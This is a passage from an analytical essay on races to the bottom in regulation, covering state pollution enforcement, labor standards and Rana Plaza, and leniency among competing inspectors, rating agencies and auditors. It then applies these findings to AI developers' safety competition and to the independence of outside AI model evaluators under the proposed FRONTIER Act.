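Finally, he argues that a federal minimum for pollution rules would only move the competition to other policies. Suppose one state attracts firms with lax pollution rules and another with lax worker safety rules. The federal minimum raises costs only in the first state, which may weaken its safety rules to keep its firms. If Congress then sets a minimum for worker safety, the states can compete on consumer protection, and after that on taxes. On this view, federal law could end the race only by taking every policy decision away from the states.

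### The replies

For *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, Engel (1997) surveyed state environmental regulators and reviewed research on where firms locate. She concluded that many states do relax their standards to attract or keep industry, but that the standards matter so little to firms that the states are unlikely to gain enough to make up for the pollution. If she is right, these states are accepting more pollution in return for investment that they would mostly have received anyway.

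Swire also objects that the competitive models assume officials can measure the costs and benefits of every decision perfectly and at no cost, when in practice they may misjudge the effects of a looser rule. The models also leave out pollution that drifts into other states or harms later generations. And they assume that officials do what citizens want, although Swire expects interest groups to push states into protecting the environment much less than citizens want.

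Revesz responds that most of these problems have nothing to do with a race. A state whose officials undervalue clean air will have weak rules even if no factory can move, and industry can lobby Congress too. He also argues that federal law sometimes worsened pollution that crosses state borders. The Clean Air Act limited how dirty the air in a state could be, which gave states a reason to encourage tall smokestacks that carried the pollution away. The number of stacks taller than 500 feet in the United States rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

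He is right that a race to the bottom requires competition to be the cause, but Engel's survey did find states relaxing their rules to attract industry. That finding is not conclusive, because the regulators surveyed may blame competition for decisions that politicians made for other reasons. To settle the question, researchers needed to observe how states responded when rival states changed their policies.

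### Do states follow their rivals down but not up?

Early tests gave little support to the race-to-the-bottom theory. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007) describes a study in which the economists Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet measured each state's strictness by manufacturers' spending on pollution control. They found that states responded to their immediate neighbors within two years and to more distant states within five. States followed rivals that started with stricter policies but not those that started with laxer ones, which looks more like a race to the top. The economist Arik Levinson also found that states reacted to their neighbors. He expected competition to intensify in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control, but found no convincing evidence that it did.

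Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, looked at how strictly states enforced surface mining rules, which is a more direct measure of what a government does than spending on pollution control. He tested whether the gap between a state's enforcement and that of its regional competitors affected the state's later enforcement. As race-to-the-bottom theory predicts, states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but the gap had no significant effect when the competitors were stricter.

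The asymmetry can matter more than the size of the reaction. Suppose three states start with 12, 10 and 8 inspections per mine. Each year, any state that is stricter than the average of the other two cuts its inspections by half the difference, and the others make no change.

| | State A | State B | State C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| After one year | 10.5 | 10 | 8 | 9.5 |
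| After two years | 9.75 | 9.63 | 8 | 9.13 |
| End | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The laxest state never changes its policy, yet the other two eventually fall to its level. If the laxer states also closed half the gap, the average would stay at 10 and all three states would end there.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for the same pattern in air, water and hazardous waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000. He found clear evidence of strategic interaction, but not of asymmetry. States responded to their competitors whether or not doing so would help them attract investment. He considered the case for a race to the top as compelling as the case for a race to the bottom.

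An average across all states could still hide a race among the most vulnerable ones, so Konisky studied susceptibility. He expected a state to respond more strongly if its economy was small, slow-growing, dependent on industries that could easily leave, or heavily polluting. For each of the three pollution laws, he measured inspections per regulated facility and enforcement actions per facility, such as violation notices and fines, which gave him six tests for each characteristic. In each test, he compared states above their region's median with those below it.

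The vulnerable states mostly did not respond more. The best evidence that they did was for small economies, but only the smaller economies responded significantly in three tests, and only the larger ones did in the other three. States whose manufacturers could leave most easily showed no significant response in any of the six tests, while states with less mobile manufacturers responded in five. If the threat of losing factories drives the race, this pattern should have been the reverse. Konisky suggests that less vulnerable states may have felt free to raise their enforcement when their rivals did.

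### A changed verdict

Later research has been more favorable to the theory. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied "No More Stringent" laws, which many states have used to bar their own environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. He found that competition between states helped spread these laws among neighbors and among a wider group of economic peers. Such a law keeps future rules from becoming stricter, even if it doesn't weaken any existing rule. Researchers can observe this form of regulatory chill because each law has a date and a text.

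Konisky and Woods, whose earlier results had pointed in different directions, jointly published *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* in 2026. The study examined 35 years of surface mining and air pollution enforcement and found robust evidence of the asymmetric pattern in both. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

For mining, this confirms what Woods had found 20 years earlier. The conclusion has changed only for air pollution, possibly because the earlier study's 16 years of data were too few to detect asymmetry, which requires estimating two responses instead of one. States may also have behaved differently in the years that study did not cover. The finding on Republican presidents suggests that national politics affects how much states compete, but it applies only to mining, and Republicans held the presidency for half of the period that Konisky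 first studied. Differences in how the two studies defined competitors or measured enforcement could matter too. The new study does not cover water or hazardous waste, so it does not change Konisky's earlier results for those programs.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the tests where only small economies responded, Konisky estimated that a 10% change in competitors' enforcement changed a state's own by 7% to 14%. If every state reacted to a 10% cut with a 14% cut, the cuts would grow with each round. But for clean air inspections, the estimated response of small economies to a 10% change was 12%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from no response to a very large one. Konisky also used the traditional method of predicting competitors' enforcement from characteristics such as income and population,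 which proved misleading in the Finnish tax study. His estimates cover increases as well as cuts, so they do not show how much enforcement was lost to competition. Konisky and Woods conclude only that a race "may depress enforcement," with potential harm to health and the environment.

### Do polluting firms move?

Early research found few signs that pollution rules affected where firms build, but later studies found more. In the research that Holzinger and Sommerer review, the clearest effects are in heavily polluting industries. One study compared US counties that met the national air standards with counties that did not, and so faced stricter rules, over the first 15 years after the Clean Air Act amendments. The counties with stricter rules lost jobs, capital and output in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that activity may have moved to the cleaner counties, so the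 country probably lost less than the comparison suggests. Another study found that lax rules abroad attracted American investment in heavily polluting industries, but made no significant difference in cleaner ones.

Other studies in the same review found little or no effect. Levinson found no systematic link between differences in state rules and where manufacturers built their plants. A third study found that the rules influenced domestic firms but not foreign ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2020* found that producers had not moved to countries with weaker rules in the way the theory predicts, according to Brink News' *Upending Conventional Wisdom on Pollution, Trade and the Race to the Bottom*.

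Cost explains much of this. The political scientist David Vogel argues that, in all but a few industries, compliance has cost too little to make rich countries choose between competitiveness and clean air. The industries with the most to gain from lax rules also tend to be the least able to move. Steel mills and chemical plants, for example, are expensive to replace, so a firm might spend more on a new plant than it would save on pollution control. States can therefore expect to influence where some new plants in dirty industries are built, but not much else.

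Officials may think they have more influence than that. When Konisky surveyed senior officials in state environmental agencies, almost 50% said enforcement was an important factor in where industry locates. This supports Engel's account, in which states weaken their rules for very little in return. Carruthers and Lamoreaux's first condition for a race, that firms move in response to regulation, may therefore be too strict, because governments only need to believe that firms do. AI developers could make the same mistake by cutting safety to win a first-mover advantage that turns out to be small.

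### Standards that rose anyway

A survey of state clean air programs found that a substantial number of states exceeded the federal standards in many kinds of program. If competition were the main influence on pollution rules, most states would do no more than federal law requires. Holzinger and Sommerer conclude from this survey and similar studies that states strengthened their programs because citizens demanded it. Even a politician who wants more factories can lose votes by supporting weak rules.

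The cross-country evidence is similar. Holzinger and Sommerer found few changes that loosened the rules, and some of those were not real cuts. In 16 cases, countries adopted a new European test for car emissions, which raised the numerical limit without making the requirement less strict. Of the 17 policies, 14 were directly related to trade, so competition should have affected them. Eight of these regulated how factories operate, the area where many scholars most expect a race to the bottom.

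However, Holzinger and Sommerer counted any new standard as an improvement, even a weak one. They also counted written rules, whereas Konisky and Woods studied enforcement. Both findings can be true, because a government can pass a stricter law and then send out fewer inspectors.

Most of the 24 countries were European, and many belonged to the European Union, which sets common environmental standards. Holzinger and Sommerer argue that governments and firms sought those standards partly to avoid competing with one another. For firms, a common standard works like a cartel, because no rival can gain an advantage by polluting more. If so, standards rose partly because governments saw the danger of a race and agreed on minimum standards to prevent it.

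### The effect of the federal floor

All of the American tests described here come from the period after Congress set national minimums. The economist Hilary Sigman writes that authorized states have "quite a free hand to conduct (or ignore) the program," so states still had plenty of room to compete over enforcement. But no state could respond to a rival by abolishing its air quality standards. The tests therefore cannot show how far standards would fall without national minimums.

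The federal minimum may have produced some of the competition that Konisky and Woods observed. If Revesz is right that such a minimum shifts competition to other areas, states that could no longer offer weaker standards had more reason to offer weaker enforcement. Without the minimum, they might have competed openly over standards and enforced them more consistently. The minimum could also explain why so many states exceeded it, since doing so is less risky when rival states cannot fall far below it.

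Before 1970, the federal government had a weaker role in controlling air pollution. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that air quality was already improving rapidly then, especially in cities, and that the race to the bottom was therefore a false rationale for the federal takeover. Cleaner air is evidence against the claim that states were sacrificing the environment wholesale. But air quality also depends on fuels, technology and the mix of industry, so it could have improved while competition kept states from passing stricter rules.

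In the Armstrong model of an AI race, developers can reduce safety to zero, and only their own fear of disaster stops them. American states have competed under a federal law that forbids the most extreme cuts to environmental standards, so their restraint is weak evidence about how AI developers would behave without such a law.

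## Countries competing on labor standards

American states compete under federal minimums for pollution, but countries face no equivalent for labor standards. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, writes conventions on workers' rights, but each government decides whether to ratify them and how strictly to enforce them. Labor standards are therefore a good test of whether competition tends to pull standards down when little prevents it.

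### Investors and exporters

A government may weaken labor standards to attract foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business in another country. It may also weaken them to help its exporters undercut foreign rivals.

These two kinds of competition could have different effects, because investors care about more than labor costs. In *Could a bad Brexit deal reduce workers' rights across Europe?*, a review funded by Britain's Trades Union Congress, Andriescu and Giles (2017) distinguish two types of investment. Some companies move one stage of production abroad to save money, while others reproduce the whole process abroad to reach a new market. The cost-saving type appears more sensitive to labor standards. A company that wants skilled workers, or worries about its reputation, may even prefer a country with strong standards. An exporter of plain T-shirts is less able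 to choose such a country, because its customers can easily buy the same shirt elsewhere.

Early evidence suggested that foreign investment and trade competition had opposite effects on labor rights. In *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?*, Mosley and Uno (2007) studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and found that countries that received more foreign investment had better labor rights, while trade competition put downward pressure on those rights. Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, object that the study did not separate the effect of investment on labor rights from the effect of labor rights on investment.

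### Competition for investment

Davies and Vadlamannati tested whether countries lower their labor standards when others do in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013). Using data on 135 countries over 17 years, they found that countries' standards moved together, and that enforcement did so more than law. The relationship was strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

In a 2011 draft, Davies and Vadlamannati studied 148 countries using an index based on 37 kinds of violations of workers' collective rights, such as limits on the right to strike. They averaged the scores of each country's rivals, giving more weight to larger economies. When that average fell by one point, the country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A typical 2.4-point fall among rivals lowered a country's own score by about 3.8%.

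Standards also persist from one year to the next, so the effect builds up. If the rivals' one-point cut is permanent, the estimates imply that the country will eventually cut its own score by about 1.6 points, a response large enough that cuts would keep growing as they passed from country to country. For enforcement alone, the eventual response is about 0.9 points, which is just small enough for the cuts to shrink as they spread. Davies and Vadlamannati did not calculate these long-run effects, and the 1.6-point response is so large that the 0.41 estimate probably reflects more than competition.

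The weights may explain why. If they are largest for the same few large economies, nearly all countries face the same average in a given year. The estimate then depends mostly on changes that countries shared over time, which a common shock could also produce. When Davies and Vadlamannati compared countries within each year instead, the slope changed from 0.41 to −5.8. They argue that this comparison is misleading because the average of a country's rivals excludes its own score, and is therefore slightly lower for countries with high standards. The objection is fair, and a slope of −5.8 is implausible.

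A better defense of the finding is that countries with weak standards responded to their rivals differently from countries with strong ones, even though standards fell at a similar rate in both groups. A typical fall among similar rivals lowered the score by 5.1% in the weak group. In the strong group, it lowered only enforcement, by 0.8%. A shared trend would not easily produce that difference.

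William Olney (2013) studied rules that protect employees from dismissal in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. According to Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, Olney found that affiliates of American companies sold more in countries with less strict rules. He also found that the strictness of a country's rules was correlated with the strictness of its neighbors' rules, which he interpreted as competition. Im and McLaren report that he estimated that countries matched their rivals' changes only in part. Olney's findings match Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race, which are that firms respond to differences in regulation and that governments respond to firms.

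Kamata adapted Olney's method to estimate how the strictness of dismissal rules affected foreign investment in 51 countries between 1985 and 2015. Making the rules 1% less strict was associated with a 1.2% larger stock of foreign investment the following year. By Kamata's rough calculation, a country that went from average strictness to one standard deviation below average would increase its stock of foreign investment by 46%.

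But it is unclear which governments face this temptation. Kamata found the relationship mainly in the 24 countries that had joined the OECD by 1985, and it may not apply to the other 27. Ardiyono and Patunru (2021) also studied competition for investment but found almost the opposite. Flexible rules on hiring and firing mattered more in developing countries, and the effect weakened or disappeared as incomes rose.

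### Competition for export markets

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested whether countries lowered their labor standards when their close export competitors did, and found that they did not. They measured how well countries protected union rights in practice, using one dataset of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and another of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

The estimated response was 0.004 in the first dataset, with a standard error of 0.025, and −0.025 in the second, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and the result was the same for low- and middle-income countries alone and for non-democracies alone. Because of how the study weighted competitors, its estimates are not comparable with Davies and Vadlamannati's 0.41. The study also found no sign of regulatory chill, since countries did not improve their practices after their competitors did.

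| Study | Competition for | Standard measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Vadlamannati | Investment | Collective labor rights, in law and practice | 135 countries, 17 years | Standards move together, especially in enforcement |
| Olney | Investment | Protection from dismissal | 26 OECD countries | Weaker rules attract investment, and neighbors' rules are correlated |
| Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi | Export markets | Union rights in practice | 137 and 144 countries, 1985–2010 | No race and no chill |

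The first two studies could be right about investment even if Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi are right about exports. A government might weaken union rights to attract a foreign car factory without reacting to the labor practices of countries that export similar cars. The studies also cover different standards, and a country can make it easier to dismiss workers without changing union rights.

Differences in method may matter too. Davies and Vadlamannati did not separate responses to rivals' cuts from responses to rivals' improvements. They inferred a race to the bottom because standards were falling overall. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested directly whether countries lowered their standards when rivals did, but did not apply the same test to competition for investment. The evidence for a race is therefore weaker than the number of positive findings suggests, even for investment.

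Studies disagree about whether competition over exports leads to a race to the bottom. In 2018, the political scientist Zhiyuan Wang reported a race, using the ten broad export categories that Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi criticized. Their only evidence of a race was weak and also came from a test with those categories, so their main result deserves more trust. They suggest that some countries may respond to cheaper competitors by moving to better products and improving labor practices.

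### How trade can raise standards and competitors can lower them

*Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) models what happens to working conditions as more countries join the world economy. In the model, making a product requires many tasks, and employers send each task to the country where it costs least. Workers value good conditions, such as longer breaks and safer workplaces, as well as wages. The model assumes that better conditions always make workers less productive, so it leaves out changes such as better lighting, which can help both workers and employers.

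In a country that does not trade, making conditions 10% better lowers output per worker, and therefore wages, by 10%. Employers compete for workers, so they offer the mix of pay and conditions that workers prefer, and the government has no reason to require better conditions.

Suppose the country starts trading with another whose workers are good at different tasks. Each country specializes, and wages rise. Better-paid workers are willing to give up more pay for better conditions, so employers provide them. The government then sets an even stricter standard, because foreigners will bear part of the cost. Stricter rules reduce how much the country's workers can produce, which makes their labor scarcer and more valuable, so wages fall by less than 10%.

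Now suppose more countries join, with workers who are good at the same tasks as the first country's workers. Competition for these tasks pushes wages down, and workers become less willing to give up pay for better conditions. The government also finds it harder to pass on the cost of strict standards, because employers can move the tasks to a similar country.

The table shows roughly how much a country's wages fall if it alone makes its standards 10% stricter. It applies the model's formulas to countries of equal size and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2, a moderate value for how easily workers in one country can replace those in another.

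| Countries trading | Wage loss if all have different skills | Wage loss for one of several similar countries trading with one different country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trade) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 11 | 5.5% | 9.9% |

Strict standards become cheaper as trade expands between countries that differ, but among similar competitors they soon cost almost as much as they would without trade. Standards in the similar countries therefore rise when trade begins, then fall toward their no-trade level as competitors arrive, but never below it. Researchers who began collecting data after the initial rise would see only the decline.

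Even that decline would not be a race to the bottom as defined here. In the model, governments choose stricter standards than is efficient because they ignore the costs they impose on other countries. This result assumes that employers already offer the conditions workers want. If workers do not know that a factory is dangerous, or cannot refuse to enter it, standards could be too low from the start.

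Some evidence fits the model. Im and McLaren describe a survey of Indonesian workers. Those in textiles and clothing, which had grown through foreign investment, earned more and reported more improvements in working conditions than those in agriculture, which had shrunk. Another study they cite found that South Korean companies responded to large minimum wage increases in 2017 and 2018 by moving some work abroad, but only to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia. Mexico may have experienced both effects the model predicts. Its trade agreement with the United States and Canada should have raised its labor standards, while China's entry into the world economy should have lowered them. Im and McLaren acknowledge that they cannot prove either effect.

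The conclusion also depends on which labor standard countries compete on. In Im and McLaren's 2021 model, governments choose how much bargaining power to give workers to help them win a share of foreign companies' profits. Making it cheaper to move work abroad does not change that choice, but as more countries compete, bargaining rights eventually fall to zero.

Im and McLaren tested for a race to the bottom using data on labor rights from 1985 to 2002. Foreign investment rose and labor rights weakened in many countries, but rights did not weaken more where investment grew more. The number of rivals competing for the same investors also had no significant effect on labor rights on average. To separate cause from effect, they predicted each country's investment from what its usual investors were spending elsewhere. These predictions were poor, so the test is not strong evidence that the average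 effect is zero.

Im and McLaren's result is compatible with Davies and Vadlamannati's. Davies and Vadlamannati estimated how strongly countries respond to one another's changes in labor standards, while Im and McLaren asked whether globalization causes countries to make the first change. Even if countries respond strongly to one another, this does little harm if no country makes a first change.

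### Laws and practices

Davies and Vadlamannati's draft scored countries' labor laws and labor practices separately. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.20, so a country's laws were a poor guide to how it treated workers.

Labor practices also responded more to competition than laws did. When rivals were weighted by the size of their economies, a typical fall in other countries' practices lowered a country's own by 3%, while the effect for laws was not significant. Laws did respond when rivals were weighted by income per person or openness to trade, but less than practices did. A government that wants to please investors may find it easier to ignore violations than to repeal a law, because repeal could draw international criticism. American states similarly kept their pollution laws but enforced them less.

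International agreements may even widen the gap between labor laws and practices. In the same draft, countries that ratified the ILO's conventions on union membership and collective bargaining later scored about 0.2 points better on laws but about 0.4 points worse on practices. In Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's later dataset, ratifying the union membership convention was also associated with worse practices, though their earlier dataset showed no significant link. Some governments may treat ratification as a substitute for enforcement. Or ratification may expose more violations, since ILO reports are among the sources for Davies and Vadlamannati's index.

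Anyone who measures standards by published rules could conclude that standards were rising while workers' treatment was getting worse. The safest approach is to measure rules, enforcement effort and results separately. Records of violations have weaknesses too. The index that Davies and Vadlamannati used counts each kind of violation at most once a year, so a country where employers broke a rule twice scores the same on that item as one where they broke it 2,000 times. An AI company's published safety framework presents the same problem as published labor rules. The framework states which risks the company tests for and what it will do when thresholds are reached, but the text could stay the same while the company spends less time on the tests.

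### Rana Plaza

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Savar, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing at least 1,132 garment workers and injuring more than 2,500 others. *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023), from BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University, reports that the authorities had closed the building as unsafe the day before. Nobody enforced the closure, and workers went in under pressure to finish urgent orders. A fire at another factory, Tazreen Fashions, had killed 112 workers five months earlier.

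Clothing brands' buying practices gave the owners of these factories little reason to spend money on safety. Two years after the collapse, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that brands seeking the lowest price showed little loyalty to their suppliers. A factory that paid for repairs could lose its orders to one that did not. Production was also moving to smaller workshops, some of them rows of sewing machines in garages or homes, which often lacked even fire extinguishers.

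After the collapse, labor groups persuaded many large European brands to sign the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement with unions on factory safety. Brands and unions both had seats on its board, and the chair, an ILO representative, could break ties. Most American brands didn't sign, but there was a second inspection program. All the Accord's signatories had agreed to the same minimum requirements, so a supplier could no longer win their orders by skipping repairs.

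Five years later, Quartz's *Two garment factory disasters a century apart* reported that the two programs had made many factories safer, thanks to the brands' economic leverage. In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) studied the wider effects on workers. As they explain on VoxEU, they used six national labor surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries, chosen for having similar wages, working conditions and other characteristics. Working conditions in the garment industry improved, and women's wages rose at first, but they also found adverse effects on several other outcomes for workers.

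The study measures the combined effect of everything that changed after the collapse, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the Accord. During this period, the government raised the minimum wage, brands paid for inspections, and retailers became more reluctant to let small factories do subcontracted work. Workers in the small factories that lost orders may also have gained much less than those in factories the brands inspected.

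Union rights improved less than building safety. Bangladesh passed a law allowing garment workers to organize and bargain collectively, but PBS's *Questions linger after Bangladesh's garment factory collapse* reported that workers had been fired for union activity. In its review ten years after the collapse, BIGD still found low pay and restrictions on forming unions. Inspectors can check whether a factory has repaired its fire exits, and a brand can stop buying if it has not, but it is harder to show that an employer fired someone for joining a union.

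The Accord also covered only factories in Bangladesh, so a brand that signed it could still choose a cheaper supplier in another country. Im and McLaren (2023) quote a 2014 commentary claiming that Western companies had begun to place orders in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia because Bangladesh was enforcing its safety rules more strictly, but a single commentary is weak evidence.

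## Inspectors and regulators competing for clients

In Bangladesh, clothing brands paid for the inspections that made factories safer, so a factory could not simply hire a more forgiving inspector. In many other industries, the business under inspection chooses the inspector and pays the bill. This can start a race to the bottom among the inspectors, even if the law holds the businesses themselves to a strict standard. It works as follows:

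1. The law requires a business or a car owner to get a certificate from an approved inspector.
2. The client chooses among several inspectors and pays the one it picks.
3. The client wants to pass, and a lenient inspector's certificate is as useful to it as a strict inspector's.
4. An inspector who fails a client may lose that client's future business to a competitor.
5. Inspectors become more lenient to keep their clients, and leniency becomes part of what they sell.

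Suppose a garage makes $30 from each emissions test and expects a regular customer to come back ten more times, so the customer's future business is worth $300. If honestly failing the car creates a 5% chance that the customer leaves for good, it costs the garage an expected $15. If a rival opens across the street and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss rises to $150.

Concern for their reputation can keep inspectors strict, because people may stop trusting certificates from an inspector known to be lenient. But this does little to restrain garages that inspect cars, since most drivers need the certificate only to satisfy the state.

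### Leniency in car inspections

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. The state restricted what facilities could charge, so they had little room to compete on price. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Cleaner cars in areas with many facilities could explain the higher pass rates, but not the greater loss of customers, which gives facilities a reason to be lenient. New facilities also appeared to use leniency to break into the market.

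Inspectors can be lenient in many ways. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* describes inspectors who test a borderline car repeatedly until it seems to pass, substitute a cleaner car, or divert the exhaust away from the equipment. Some do not test the car at all. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported the arrest of four New York City inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for untested vehicles. States can run inspections themselves instead of relying on competing garages. Pierce and Snyder found that 11 states used state-run facilities, while 27 used multiple licensed private firms.

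### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Agencies originally charged investors but switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

For years, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in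 air, water and truck transport. These differences between industries let Becker and Milbourn compare how the older agencies behaved when they faced more or less competition.

As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings moved closer to the top of the scale and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, "investment grade" companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

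Borrowers could not easily escape a bad rating by switching agencies, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all public corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency spends money on accurate ratings now to win business later, and it has less reason to do so if it expects to share that business with a rival.

Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had grown fastest in industries where companies were hard to rate anyway. Accounting data predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as elsewhere. They also used Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict its later growth, so that later changes in rating quality could not influence the prediction. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's share, corrected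 for this problem differently, and found no relation between competition and inflated ratings. The evidence on corporate bonds is therefore more contested than the evidence on emissions tests.

The effect of competition on government debt ratings seems to depend on which rival gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

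### Government agencies that depend on fees

Government agencies can also compete for clients if they depend on fees from companies that can choose their regulator. European drug regulation came to work this way in the 1990s. From January 1998, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in more than one European Union country had to use a common European procedure instead of applying to each country separately. National agencies did much of the review work, and companies paid them for it. Abraham (2002), in *Making regulation responsive to commercial interests*, wrote that the agencies had come to depend heavily on these fees and were competing with one another for them.

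*Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* (Abraham and Lewis, 1999) draws on 42 interviews with regulators and industry staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies competed mainly on speed and were under pressure to present themselves as the fastest at reviewing drugs. At least half of the regulators worried that this competition, together with the move to common safety standards, threatened public health. The Swedish regulators were the most anxious, while most of the industry staff expected no harm.

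These interviews show that regulators were concerned, but they don't measure harm. Abraham and Lewis could not verify the regulators' worries or the industry's optimism, because the procedures were secret. Faster reviews are also not necessarily careless, since an agency may have hired more staff or removed delays. The regulators knew the work firsthand, but some may have disliked the new system for other reasons, such as the loss of national control.

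### Changing who chooses and who pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed auditors' incentives and observed the results. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory hires and pays. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. It could also decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

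The audits were still unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors often charged less for an audit than the pollution readings would have cost to take, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. Half the factories in each region, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

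- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the readings and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, many of them putting it just below. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The same auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing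 bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution at these factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Honest reports exposed those factories to the harshest penalties, which the regulator saved for readings far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more honest audits might have changed little.

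The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The study did not vary the number of auditors competing for work, so it measures the effect of competition less directly than the New York study. It does show that certification and the threat of decertification were not enough while factories still hired their own auditors.

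### Who judges AI models

AI companies increasingly ask outside organizations to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities or review their safety work. These evaluators may face the same pressures as Gujarat's auditors. This prediction is based on other industries, since the studies above did not measure leniency in AI evaluations.

In voluntary evaluations, the AI company chooses the evaluator. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies use outside assessors to check their safety conclusions and to supplement their own teams' expertise or staffing. An evaluator in the second role is more like a contractor than a judge. Many evaluators are also small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess.

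An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still soften its criticism of them to keep getting their permission to test unreleased models or read internal records. Some groups are less exposed to this pressure. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of the research organization Redwood wrote that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" but not a threat to its existence.

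Government testing removes the company's choice of evaluator. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the US government early access to their models for review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center does not have to compete for clients as long as it is the only one. If companies could satisfy several countries by passing a review in any one of them, those countries' centers could face the same pressure as the European drug agencies.

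### Proposals to license evaluators

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire an outside verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would need a verifier.

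| | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act's annual audit | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Random assignment | The AI company | The AI company, among license holders |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool, later tied to accuracy | The company may pay, but not based on the result | Commerce would write rules on funding and conflicts of interest |
| Access | Visits to take readings | All necessary records, staff and systems, under security rules | The same, and the report must describe any material limits |
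| Who receives the report | The factory and the regulator | The company, which publishes a redacted copy | Commerce and the company at the same time |

A rule against payments that depend on the result prevents outright bribery, but it leaves the main incentive to pass clients in place. In the garage example, the customer pays $30 whether the car passes or fails, and the garage still loses $150 by failing it. An AI evaluator could have much more at stake, because it has only about five possible clients and losing one would mean losing a fifth of its market.

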